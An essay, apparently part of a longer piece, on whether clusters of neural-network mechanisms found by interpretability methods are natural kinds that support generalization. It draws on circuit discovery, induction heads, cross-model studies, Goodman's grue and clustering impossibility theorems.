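# Are clusters of model mechanisms natural kinds that support generalization to new inputs?

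## What is clustered, and what it means for a cluster to project

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained neural network's outputs by finding the parts responsible and working out how they interact. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) uses "mechanism" as philosophers of science do, to mean a set of entities and activities organized to produce some phenomenon. In a language model, the phenomenon might be completing a sentence with the right name, and the entities are pieces of the network's computation.

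Researchers also sort mechanisms into groups of prompts that a model processes in similar ways, components that play similar roles, or whole models that reached similar internal solutions. A mechanism cluster is a group that an algorithm forms from measurements of model internals. Groups are useful largely because what a researcher learns from closely studying fifty members might also apply to members nobody has studied. It is reasonable to expect this only if the group reflects something about the model and is not just an artifact of the sorting procedure.

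Philosophers discuss the same problem under the heading of natural kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) describes a natural kind as a grouping that reflects the structure of the world rather than just human interests. The chemical elements are the standard example. One of the usual criteria is that a kind should support induction, or inference from examined cases to unexamined ones. The word "natural" need not exclude things people make, and Khalidi's *Natural Kinds* (2024) points out that many philosophers accept kinds of artifacts, such as hand axes and canoes. Khalidi contrasts kinds with arbitrary groups, such as round and green things. Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls all fit that description but have nothing else in common.

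### Circuits, ablation and attribution

Most current language models are transformers, built from layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of artificial neurons that transforms the information at a single position. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) represents a model as a directed graph G = (N, E). The nodes N are components such as heads and MLPs, and the edges E are the direct causal pathways between them. A circuit C is a subgraph, usually small, that researchers propose as the mechanism for a behavior.

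One much-studied behavior is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model should complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". To find out which edges matter, a researcher ablates them, replacing their activity with zero, an average value, or their value on a counterfactual prompt with a different correct answer. An edge matters if ablating it changes the output a great deal.

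Doing this one edge at a time is slow, since OpenAI's GPT-2 Small has on the order of ten thousand edges and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has about a million. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is faster. It gives each edge an attribution score, which estimates how much that edge contributed on that prompt. To compute the score, EAP takes the difference between the edge's activation on the prompt and on the counterfactual, and multiplies it by the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to small changes in that activation. Two forward passes through the model and one backward pass are enough to score every edge. A gradient measured at one point can mislead when the response is curved, so *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) proposed EAP-IG, which also uses gradients at points between the two activations.

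Researchers then average the scores over a dataset, rank the edges, and keep the smallest top-ranked set that preserves the behavior. They measure preservation by faithfulness:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference, the gap between the raw scores the model assigns to the correct answer and to the counterfactual one. G is the intact model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. Suppose the intact model scores "Mary" 4 points above the counterfactual name, so m(G) = 4. With everything ablated, "Mary" scores 1 point below it, so m(∅) = −1. With only the circuit left running, "Mary" scores 3 points above it, so m(C) = 3. Then f = (3 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.8, the level researchers commonly require of a circuit. The score can also go above 1 or below 0. A circuit that omits a component working against the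 correct answer might give m(C) = 4.5 and f = 1.1, and a circuit with m(C) = −2 gives f = −0.2.

High faithfulness does not establish that a circuit is a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues showed this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with two tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one box. The circuit they found on addition alone had a faithfulness score of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding. The entity-binding circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. They then ran the same discovery procedure on a half-and-half mixture of the tasks, and averaging combined the two mechanisms into one circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. The combination was visible in the circuit's edges but not in its faithfulness scores. Of the edges, 28 percent belonged to both of the separate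 circuits, 15 percent only to the addition circuit, 55 percent only to the entity-binding circuit, and 2 percent to neither.

### From scores to clusters

As a remedy, Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before averaging. Their procedure, which is typical of the field, is as follows.

1. Compute an attribution score for every edge on every prompt, so that each prompt becomes a list of up to a million numbers.
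2. Reduce each list to ones and zeros, marking the smallest set of edges that together hold 99 percent of that prompt's total attribution.
3. Compress the lists to 20 numbers each with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the prompts differ most.
4. Run k-means on the compressed lists. The algorithm places K centers, assigns each prompt to the nearest one, moves each center to the average of its prompts, and repeats until the assignments settle.
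5. Choose K, either with a statistical criterion or by setting it to the number of subgroups already known to be in the data.

Circuit discovery then runs separately on each group. On a GPT-2 dataset that mixed IOI sentences with a sequence-completion task, the procedure returned seven clusters, each containing prompts from only one task. This is encouraging, but the text of the two tasks differs so much that almost any reasonable method might have separated them. K-means also returns K groups even when the data has no gaps. Rai and colleagues therefore treat their clusters as hypotheses about mechanisms, to be tested by how the resulting circuits behave.

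Changes in the procedure can change the groups. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) applied a different algorithm, average-linkage clustering, to circuits traced on individual IOI prompts. This algorithm builds a tree by repeatedly merging the two groups whose members are closest on average. The tree showed several families of circuits where earlier work had looked for one. The families tended to match sentence templates more closely when circuits were described by their edges rather than their nodes, and more closely still when they were described by the separate directions of signal that each edge carries. The match also depended on the model, and in Google's Gemma the circuits seemed to follow finer details of the prompt than its template. The closer match under finer descriptions may mean that coarse descriptions hide real differences in mechanism,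 or that fine ones mostly record differences in wording.

Researchers cluster components within a model as well as prompts. Attention heads can share a role. Induction heads, for instance, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever came after it. Single neurons are harder to group because many respond to several unrelated things, so interpretability researchers often work with features instead. Features here are directions in the space of a model's activations that correspond to some property of the input, such as a language or a sentiment. Researchers extract them with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks trained to reconstruct activations from a few active entries in a large dictionary. Williams and colleagues note that the number and fineness of the features vary with the experimenter's settings, so the features may already depend on a method before anyone clusters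 them.

Whole models can also be clustered. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) examined whether models trained on the same kind of data behave alike on unseen data when they have similar internal structures.

What counts as a new case depends on what is clustered. For a cluster of prompts, it is a new prompt. For a cluster of components, it may be a head in another layer or network, and for a cluster of models, it is another training run. Evidence that one type of cluster generalizes is therefore weak evidence that the others do.

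### Grue, and which similarities support induction

Nelson Goodman showed that a group can fit every observation and still be useless for prediction. He defined a thing as "grue" if it is observed before some future date t and is green, or is not observed before t and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two generalizations imply different colors for emeralds first observed after t. Goodman called predicates like "green" projectible, meaning that findings about examined instances are good evidence about unexamined ones.

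Goodman showed that whether a predicate's definition mentions a date depends on which predicates a speaker starts with. "Bleen" is the reverse of "grue", blue if observed before t and otherwise green. A speaker who starts from "grue" and "bleen" has to mention the date to define "green", as grue if observed before t and otherwise bleen. The date in the definition of "grue" is therefore no reason to reject it, and Hatef (2024) concludes in *Projectibility and Science* that nothing in the syntax of the two predicates settles which one to use. A version of this problem arises in machine learning because deductive logic forces no relationship between seen and unseen data, as *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) observes. Every learner that extrapolates therefore relies on an inductive bias, a set of assumptions about how the data are related.

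Grue-like groups of prompts are easy to build. For example, a "boxsum" prompt could be defined as one that asks either what is in a box or for the sum of two numbers. If a researcher collects several hundred boxsum prompts, all about boxes, and finds a circuit that is faithful on them, each prompt supports the claim that the circuit explains boxsum prompts as much as the claim that it explains box prompts. But the circuit would probably do much worse on a boxsum prompt such as "10 + 50 =", judging by the Llama results above, where the entity-binding circuit drops from 0.60 to 0.12. Holding back a random fifth of the original prompts as a test would not have exposed the error, because those prompts were also about boxes.

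No researcher would propose "boxsum" as a category, because a reader of English can see that its two halves don't belong together. But that judgment is based on the text, and the model's computation may divide prompts differently. Rai and colleagues found a circuit in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using box prompts that all asked about the first object in the list. The circuit scored 0.93 on those prompts but 0.27 on prompts that asked about the eighth object. Although "box prompts" is an ordinary category, a finding based only on first-object questions would have failed to generalize to eighth-object ones, much as a finding about one half of "boxsum" might fail to generalize to the other.

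The central question of the philosopher W. V. Quine's 1969 essay on natural kinds was which similarities induction can rely on. His answer to Goodman was that two green emeralds resemble each other more than a green one and a blue one do, even if the latter two are both grue, and that induction relies on such resemblances. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) explains that Quine trusted them because evolution shaped human perception to track properties when doing so helped our ancestors survive. Quine regarded these perceived resemblances as only a starting point. Similarity in color strikes people as deep, but science found it to be shallow. In zoology, common ancestry can replace appearance as the basis for similarity. *Evolution Quotes* (2012), on the blog Evolving Thoughts, reproduces a passage in which Quine describes a move toward "the remoter objectivity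 of a similarity determined by scientific hypotheses".

Hatef sorts answers to Goodman's riddle by where they locate the advantage of "green" over "grue". Goodman located it in language, in a word's past use. Quine located it in cognition. Realists locate it in the world, holding that projectible words pick out real properties or kinds.

Quine's evolutionary reason for trusting our sense of similarity does not extend to mechanism clusters, because natural selection did not equip us to compare lists of a million attribution scores. We group emeralds by an innate sense of similarity, but a clustering algorithm groups mechanisms by a distance measure that a researcher chose. That measure may be a poor guide. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* found that a circuit's overlap with another circuit does not always imply that it is faithful. Quine's account would recommend a similarity measure based on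 a tested theory of how the model computes, but interpretability does not yet have a general theory of that sort.

Successful prediction alone may not settle the matter. Buckner discusses image classifiers that rely on patterns people cannot see. Networks trained only on images carrying such patterns classified ordinary photographs well, so the patterns hold real information, but Buckner still asks whether they are features of the objects or artifacts of deep learning. Artifacts such as lens flares can also be useful for prediction, yet scientists usually regard them as an obstacle to theory.

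Projectibility also comes in degrees. Valero (2023), in *Bare Projectibilism and Natural Kinds*, defends the view that a kind's naturalness is its degree of projectibility, with "discovered on a Tuesday" near the bottom and "water" or "tiger" near the top. Jade, an example Valero takes from the philosopher P. D. Magnus, is an awkward case. It is usually not counted as a natural kind because the name covers two different minerals, yet both are hard and make good tools, and a finding about hardness carries over from one to the other. The circuit from the mixture of addition and entity binding is rather like jade. It supports the inference that ablating everything outside it will leave both behaviors largely intact, but not the inference that a given edge plays the same role on every prompt.

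A claim that a cluster projects therefore has to specify a property, a range of new cases, and a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding which new cases belong to the cluster. The property should be more common among the new members than among inputs in general. The membership rule is a gap in current practice. Rai and colleagues leave open how to assign new prompts to their clusters. Assigning a prompt to the nearest k-means center would require its attribution scores, and computing them in their set-up requires a known correct answer and a matching counterfactual.

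### Four grades of unseen input

We can distinguish four grades of difference between new inputs and the examined ones, ordered roughly from where random sampling helps most to where it helps least.

**Grade 1** is projection to held-out prompts from the same source. For each version of a task, Rai and colleagues used 600 prompts to find a circuit and kept 200 others for testing. When both sets are random draws from one source, ordinary statistics can estimate how well a finding carries over. A grue-like group passes this test easily, because the source never produces the cases where the group would fail.

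**Grade 2** covers new variants of the same task, where the surface form changes but the relation between input and correct output stays the same. Rai and colleagues built 32 variants of their four tasks by changing complexity (three people in an IOI sentence instead of two), syntax (passive instead of active), or domain (single letters instead of names). The drop from 0.93 to 0.27 on box prompts is a failure at this grade.

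In **Grade 3**, the new inputs come from a distribution on which rules that agreed in training disagree. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* trained models to classify strings of parentheses, using data that fit two rules perfectly: that opening and closing parentheses are equal in number, and that they nest properly. The string "())(" satisfies only the first rule. Accuracy on data like the training set cannot reveal which rule a model follows. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes the same situation in machine translation, where a model can be read as using a person's profession as a proxy for gender or as using gender directly. Both readings are reproducible, and only their differing predictions outside the original distribution can be used to decide which one justifies an intervention.

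**Grade 4: rare or deliberately chosen inputs.** If a type of input makes up one prompt in a million, a random test set of 200 prompts has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of containing it. Adversarial inputs are worse because someone has searched for them. In an example Buckner recounts, a classifier labeled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence after a change too slight for people to notice.

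There are three views of what a mechanism cluster is. The first is that training produces real kinds inside models, much as causal processes hold together the shared traits of a species (philosophers call such kinds homeostatic property clusters), and that a good clustering method discovers them. The second is that the clusters are products of the chosen measure, algorithm and number of clusters (K), and would change or disappear under other, equally defensible choices. The third is that there are many correct ways to divide up a model, and that a category is real only relative to a purpose, such as predicting the model's outputs or controlling them.

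## The view that clusters are real kinds produced by training

Realists, who regard mechanism clusters as real kinds produced by training, need to explain why what is true of a cluster's known members would also be true of new ones. The philosopher Richard Boyd gave the most influential explanation for natural kinds in general.

### Boyd's property clusters

Boyd's theory is that many kinds are homeostatic property clusters. Members of such a kind share a loose set of properties, and a causal mechanism keeps those properties occurring together. No single property is essential, so the kind's boundary can be fuzzy. Species are the usual example. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025), which applies the theory to AI capabilities, lists reproduction, shared ancestry and adaptation to a niche among the mechanisms that hold a species' traits together.

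The causal mechanism justifies the inference. A zoologist who has seen only a tiger's head can predict a good deal about the rest of the tiger, because the same process produced both. No shared process produced the group of round green things, so learning that one is edible is little evidence that the next one is.

In a neural network, training would have to play this causal role. The training objective rewards a language model for predicting the next token, which favors structures that improve prediction across a lot of text. The data determine which structures those are. The architecture limits what can form, and the optimizer, which adjusts the weights in small steps, makes some solutions easier to reach than others. If these causes tend to produce several properties together, then finding some of the properties in an unfamiliar attention head is evidence that it has the others.

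The analogy with species is weaker once training ends. Reproduction and selection maintain a species for as long as it exists. Gradient descent does something similar during training, since a change that harms prediction raises the loss and later updates tend to reverse it. But this correction stops when the weights are fixed, so the connections learned in training must be what holds a mechanism's properties together on a new prompt.

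### Khalidi's causal networks

Ereshefsky and Reydon (2014), in *Scientific kinds*, describe Boyd's theory as becoming the received view in the philosophy of science but object that it neglects many kinds. Khalidi (2015), in *Natural kinds as nodes in causal networks*, makes a similar objection using gold, which is about as good an example of a natural kind as there is, yet has no feedback process that keeps its properties in balance. Khalidi therefore keeps Boyd's emphasis on causation but drops the requirements of a single mechanism and of homeostasis.

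On Khalidi's account, a kind has core properties that cause a range of derivative ones. The core properties of gold are its atomic number, 79, and a mass number within a narrow range. When enough such atoms come together under ordinary conditions, these properties cause gold's color, its density of 19.3 grams per cubic centimeter and its melting point of 1337 K. In a diagram with arrows running from causes to effects, a natural kind is a node with many outgoing arrows. We can also infer a cause from its effects, or one effect from another. A precise enough description of a sample's color, luster and malleability is good evidence about its melting point, because the same core properties cause all of them.

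Khalidi distinguishes two ways in which kinds can be more or less projectible, by how reliably their generalizations hold and by how many they support. Electrons have few properties beyond the charge, mass and spin that physicists use to identify them, but those properties go together very strictly. Tigers support many more generalizations, but with more exceptions.

This account also explains why a uniform group can fail to be a kind. Khalidi imagines a factory that mass-produces identical widgets at a billionaire's whim. The widgets have the same mass, length and composition only because the blueprint specifies them, and having these properties together doesn't reliably lead to anything else. A cluster of prompts could be like this. If k-means groups prompts by their attribution scores, the members have similar scores because that is how they were grouped. A realist has to find something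 else the members share, such as failing in the same way when a researcher ablates the same head.

### The periodic table of features

Interpretability researchers had a version of realism before anyone was clustering attribution scores. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues (2020) proposed what became known as the universality hypothesis, that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They wrote that if the strongest form of the hypothesis were true, researchers could draw up a "periodic table of visual features" and look for its entries in each new model. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to study a handful of important models one by one. They also allowed for intermediate cases, in which some lessons transfer between models and others do not.

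Olah and colleagues drew their evidence from image classifiers. They found neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle, and neurons that detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture, in four architectures: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. Some of these low-level features also formed in models trained on Places365, a dataset of scenes, instead of the more common ImageNet. Olah and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal and left open whether such features were the exception or the rule.

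They also said that better evidence would include the connections between neurons. Correlated activity is not enough, because two neurons can fire on mostly the same images while detecting different things, as a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies might. In InceptionV1, a curve detector receives positive input from earlier detectors that lie along the same arc and negative input from those facing the opposite way. To show that this circuit is universal, a researcher would have to find the same pattern of weights in other networks. Comparing features across language models is even harder, partly because sparse autoencoders do not always recover the same features from one run to the next.

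### How an induction head works

In language models, induction heads are a better candidate for an entry in the periodic table. If a text mentions "Priya Nair" and repeats "Priya" some sentences later, an induction head makes "Nair" a more likely next word, in three steps.

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head looks back one position from "Nair" and records there that the preceding token was "Priya".
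2. At the second "Priya", the induction head, in a later layer, searches for a position with that record and finds "Nair".
3. The induction head copies "Nair" forward, raising its score as the next token.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the circuit needs two layers because "Nair" and the second "Priya" share no information until the first head supplies it.

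The history of the term "induction head" fits Boyd's theory well. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) admitted that their group's earlier work had defined it vaguely. The group had found "a cluster of behaviors and mechanisms that tended to occur together" and named the heads in it. For the new study, they chose a narrow test. They showed a model a random sequence of tokens twice, and counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the token that would come next if the pattern repeated and raised that token's score.

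Olsson and colleagues analyzed 34 transformers over the course of training, with more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. In models of every size with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly early in training. In-context learning, which they measured as the improvement in prediction between the 50th and the 500th token of a text, rose sharply at the same time. When they changed the architecture so that induction heads could form at a different time, the rise in in-context learning shifted to match. Some of the heads also completed looser patterns, in which the earlier text was only similar to the current text. None of these findings follows from the definition of an induction head, so they count toward induction heads being a kind in Khalidi's sense.

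The evidence is weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues had strong causal evidence that induction heads produce most in-context learning in small attention-only models, but mainly correlational evidence for large models with MLPs. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later added some causal evidence, using synthetic sequences that a model could predict only by learning from context. Ablating all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance, while a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Ablating an equal number of other heads had little effect.

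Predicting synthetic sequences is only one form of in-context learning, however. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares induction heads with a rival explanation, function-vector heads. The core of the induction-head kind seems secure, but researchers still disagree about how much these heads contribute to in-context learning, one of their most important supposed effects.

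### Recurrence across training runs

A researcher who finds a mechanism in each of two models needs a way to decide whether the two are the same. A head's number within its layer doesn't help, because the numbering is arbitrary. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, gives the example of a researcher who finds two heads in layer 4 that track noun phrases and reports them as heads 1 and 2. There is no reason to expect heads 1 and 2 to do the same job in another training run.

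Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five axes along which mechanisms in different models might correspond:

- **Functional:** they do the same thing.
- **Developmental:** they form at a similar point in training.
- **Positional:** they sit in similar layers, counted either absolutely or relative to the model's depth.
- **Relational:** they interact with other components in similar ways.
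- **Configurational:** they correspond to similar regions of the space of weights.

Trott regards only the first as necessary for two circuits to count as implementing the same function. Agreement on the others strengthens the case that the two circuits are the same mechanism. Induction heads do well on the first four.

To test the framework, Trott looked for a simpler component, the 1-back head, which attends to the immediately preceding token. The study used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released nine training runs at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The runs at a given size differ in their random seed, which sets the initial weights. Trott gave each model ten English stories and scored every head h on each sentence:

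R_h = (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ A_h(i, i − 1), summed from i = 2 to n

Here n is the number of tokens in the sentence, and A_h(i, i − 1) is the share of attention that head h directs from token i to the token before it. A head that always gave 90 percent of its attention to the previous token would score 0.9.

In all four model sizes, 1-back heads formed at about the same time, with strong 1-back attention appearing after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95 percent of the variance in the models' highest scores. Much of that variance comes from the rise in scores that every model goes through, so the fit mainly reflects their similar timing. Larger models, however, developed 1-back attention somewhat earlier and faster, and reached higher peaks. The average correlation between two models' trajectories was 0.99 for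 models of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes.

They were less consistent in where the heads formed. In the smallest Pythia models, the strongest 1-back heads appeared in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others, and the location varied even more between model sizes. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) likewise found that the smallest Pythia models' ability to work out the meaning of ambiguous words developed along a similar path in every run, but that the layer containing the key heads varied.

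A realist can accept variation in position, since a kind need not have a fixed location. The larger limitation is that Trott identified 1-back heads by where they attend and did not ablate them, so the study shows that an attention pattern recurs, but not whether heads with that pattern have the same function in each model.

### One task, three implementations

In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) tested this directly in three models that each use about a billion parameters per token. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers trained on different collections of text. OLMoE 1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters. OLMoE's training data came from the same source as OLMo's.

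Xu used four tasks. In IOI, the model completes a sentence with the right name. In the greater-than task, it completes a range of years with a later year. In the successor task, it continues a sequence such as the days of the week. In the variable binding task, it is told which cities two people live in and has to name the city of one of them. For each task, Xu selected groups of heads by their attention patterns, ablated each group, and compared the damage with that from ablating random heads in the same layers.

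The table shows which group of heads mattered most for each task and model, and how many percentage points accuracy changed when those heads were ablated. "Task-specific" heads are those with the attention pattern Xu expected the task to require.

| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | previous-token, −82 | S-Inhibition, −32 | name-mover, −18 |
| Greater-than | task-specific, −69 | none with a large effect on accuracy | previous-token, −6 |
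| Successor | task-specific, −38 | task-specific, −81 | previous-token, −58 |
| Variable binding | task-specific, −16, after excluding heads that mostly attend to the first token | previous-token, −32 | previous-token, −38 |

The IOI row is the hardest for a realist to explain. All three models scored the correct name above the wrong one on nearly every prompt, but they relied on different heads. Ablating the previous-token heads nearly eliminated Pythia's ability to complete the sentences, but it raised accuracy by 6 points in OLMo and by 26 in OLMoE. OLMo depended most on S-Inhibition heads, which attend to the repeated name and suppress it, while OLMoE depended most on name-mover heads, which attend to the correct name and copy it to the output.

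All three models had heads with the name-mover pattern. Ablating them lowered OLMoE's accuracy by 18 points, compared with less than 1 for random heads. It lowered OLMo's accuracy by 17 points, but ablating random heads lowered it by about 10. In Pythia, ablating the name-mover heads raised accuracy by 7 points. If name-mover heads were a property cluster in Boyd's sense, finding the attention pattern in a new model should have been good evidence of the heads' causal role. It was poor evidence in these models, which should reduce confidence that Trott's 1-back heads all do the same job.

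The study's evidence is limited. It covers a single training run of each model, so it cannot separate differences between model families from differences between random seeds. Xu also reports that, at baseline, GPT-2 Small prefers the correct name on only 57 percent of the IOI prompts, which is odd because earlier researchers had mapped the original IOI circuit in that model. A replication with several seeds and other prompts would help.

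The models also look more similar in the results than in Xu's summary, where Xu emphasizes that no two of the twelve combinations of task and model share the same most important group of heads at a comparable effect size. Previous-token heads are the most important group in five of the twelve. On variable binding, they are the most important group in both OLMo and OLMoE, the two models with the same source of training data, and ablating them removes about 41 percent of the original accuracy in each (32 points out of 79, and 38 out of 91).

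### Shared constraints and the realist's reply

When mechanisms recur, the reason may be narrower than the strongest form of universality implies. Some researchers argue that capable networks converge because they are all approaching the best representation of one reality. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) instead explains convergence using the biological concept of an "Umwelt", the world as a particular organism perceives it. A bee, for example, sees ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people cannot, but does not see red. The paper argues that a network's Umwelt is set by its architecture, training data and objective, and that networks develop similar representations to the extent that these constraints overlap.

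They point out that the usual comparisons draw on a narrow sample. Vision models learn from photographs that people took of human environments, often by sorting them into categories that people named. Convergence among such models might disappear in a broader sample. They predict partial alignment, with several clusters of systems that each suit a different set of constraints. They also argue that the differences between systems are often systematic. For example, many image classifiers rely on texture where people rely on shape, which is hard to dismiss as random error in systems approaching a common optimum.

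Bosch and colleagues discuss representations, mostly in comparisons between networks and brains, so their argument applies to circuits only by extension. But it does apply to Trott's experiment, because all 36 Pythia models learned from the same text with closely related architectures, so their agreement fits either explanation.

A realist can accept most of this. Boyd's theory requires a cause that keeps properties together, not a single best solution, and shared constraints are such a cause. On this view, the Umwelt argument limits how far a kind extends but doesn't show that the kind is unreal. Induction heads could be a real kind among transformers trained on human text even if a very different system had nothing like them.

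The realist can answer Xu by treating the components of circuits, rather than whole circuits, as the natural kinds. Chemists expect every planet to have the same elements, but not the same minerals. Previous-token heads and induction heads might likewise be the elements of a transformer, while a circuit for IOI is a compound that different models assemble differently. Small networks that learn modular addition by either the "clock" or the "pizza" algorithm might be a similar case. Xu's results offer some support for this reply, since previous-token heads matter in all three models, though for different tasks. *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of models that process computer code, also suggests that whether mechanisms are universal depends on the level at which they are compared. The ranking of languages by how much they share circuits was consistent across models, but the amount of sharing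 varied.

If realists can answer every divergence this way, by moving to a lower level or pointing to a difference in training, no result could count against their view. To avoid this, they would have to predict in advance which models will share a mechanism. Trott suggests that one marker of progress for the field would be a classification of models that yields such predictions. Xu, for example, predicts that circuits in mixture-of-experts models will tend to build on previous-token heads, and names Mixtral and DBRX as models on which to test this. The evidence so far comes from three tasks in one such model, with IOI as an exception.

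Moving down a level also makes the view less useful to safety researchers, who usually want to know how a model performs a whole task, such as deciding whether to comply with a request. If only the simplest components are kinds, researchers could know that a new model has them and still know little about how it combines them.

### From new models to new inputs

Even if a mechanism recurs in every model with a given kind of training, findings about how it handles one set of prompts may not hold for others. Khalidi defines projectibility for pairs of predicates. For example, we can infer "is green" from "is an emerald", but not "is oval". Trott's results support an inference from "is a Pythia model" to "develops 1-back attention by about step 2,000". Projecting to new inputs requires a different pair, such as "is a prompt in this cluster" and "depends on these heads". Trott's experiment provides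 little evidence about that pair because it varied the model and kept the stories the same.

Models from different training runs can also share the same flaw. In the parentheses task described earlier, the training data fit both a counting rule and a nesting rule. If every run produced a model that only counted, a researcher who mistook the counting mechanism for a nesting mechanism would make the same wrong prediction about "())(" for every model. More training runs would make the mistake look better supported. Conversely, a mechanism that formed in just one run could work the same way on every prompt that model receives.

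Recurrence at the level of a task is no more reliable. In each of the three models they studied, Rai and colleagues found pairs of indirect object identification (IOI) variants where neither variant's circuit worked on the other.

Induction heads are a more promising case for projection to new inputs because of how they work, not because of how many models have them. The rule is the same whatever the two tokens are, and Olsson and colleagues tested it on random sequences quite unlike ordinary text. Anyone who understands the three steps has grounds to expect an induction head to handle a name that never appeared in training. Olsson and colleagues add the condition that patterns early in the text must be representative of later ones. Suppose a hospital record reads "Room 12: Nair" and a later entry, written after the patients have changed rooms, begins "Room 12:". An induction head would probably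 still promote "Nair". The finding about how the mechanism works would carry over to this record, but the finding that it helps the model predict correctly would not.

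## The view that clusters are artifacts of the method

Induction heads make a good case for realism partly because researchers identified them with a fixed test instead of a clustering algorithm. Most groups of prompts and features come from algorithms such as k-means, which return groups whether or not the data contain any. A skeptic can therefore accept induction heads as a real kind and still regard most mechanism clusters as artifacts of the clustering.

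### The ugly duckling theorem

In 1969, the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that objects have no overall similarity until someone decides which properties count. The result is called the ugly duckling theorem because it implies that a duckling resembles a swan as much as two swans resemble each other. Watanabe treated every possible class of objects as a property and measured the similarity of two objects by how many classes contain both. By this measure, all pairs of distinct objects are equally similar.

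Two IOI prompts, P and Q, and an addition prompt, R, form eight possible classes, counting the empty one. P and Q share two of these classes, {P, Q} and {P, Q, R}, and P and R also share two, {P, R} and {P, Q, R}. With n objects there are 2^n classes, and any pair shares 2^(n−2) of them. The class {P, R} looks as contrived as "boxsum", but ruling it out requires a judgment about which properties matter.

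Researchers decide which similarities count when they choose how to turn prompts into lists of numbers. Because Rai and colleagues reduce attribution scores to ones and zeros, an edge that decides the answer counts the same as one that barely passes the threshold. Another researcher could reasonably weight edges by their scores and might get different groups.

The usual reply to Watanabe's theorem is that it shows only that grouping requires some bias, and that some biases are better than others. Chemists who sort samples by atomic number are also choosing a property, but on Khalidi's account it is a good choice because atomic number causes so many other properties. The equivalent for a network would be to group prompts by whatever has large causal effects on the output. I think this reply works, but researchers still have to show that a given measure tracks causes, and attribution scores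 only estimate them.

### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

Suppose the researcher has settled on a measure, so that every pair of prompts has a distance. The choice of algorithm is still open. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considered three properties that a clustering algorithm might be expected to have:

- Scale invariance: multiplying every distance by the same positive number does not change the groups.
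- Richness: for every way of dividing the points into groups, there are some distances that would produce it.
- Consistency: if members of the same group move closer together and members of different groups move farther apart, the groups stay the same.

Kleinberg proved that no clustering algorithm has all three properties. The conflict is easy to see with two points. There is only one distance between them, and scale invariance requires the same clustering whatever that distance is. The algorithm must therefore always join the points or always separate them, which violates richness.

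With more points, an algorithm can have any two of the properties. For three prompts at positions 0, 3 and 10 on a line, an algorithm that joins the closest points first needs a rule for when to stop.

1. Stop when two groups remain. This gives {0, 3} and {10}, but the rule can never return one group or three, so it lacks richness.
2. Join only points that are at most 4 apart. This gives the same two groups. If we double all the distances, however, the first two points are 6 apart and the rule separates them, so it lacks scale invariance.
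3. Join only points whose distance is at most a fifth of the largest distance. The limit is 2, so all three points stay separate. If the third point moves from 10 to 100, the limit rises to 20 and the first two points merge, although they are no closer than before. The rule lacks consistency.

K-means with a fixed K resembles the first rule. When researchers set K to the number of subgroups they already know about, as Rai and colleagues sometimes do, the number of clusters is not evidence of how many mechanisms there are.

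Ackerman and Ben-David, in *Measures of Clustering Quality*, reply that the impossibility is largely a product of Kleinberg's formalism. They propose stating such principles for measures of clustering quality instead of for clustering algorithms. Others object to consistency itself. If the members of one group draw together into two tight knots, all the distances within the group may shrink, so consistency forbids splitting it even though most people would now see two groups.

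The reply most relevant to mechanism clusters is in *Wide Gaps and Clustering Axioms* (2023), which shows that a version of k-means can have all three properties if the data fall into groups separated by wide gaps, although the proof uses very large gaps. Whether attribution scores have gaps of any size is an empirical question, and k-means output alone is not enough to settle it.

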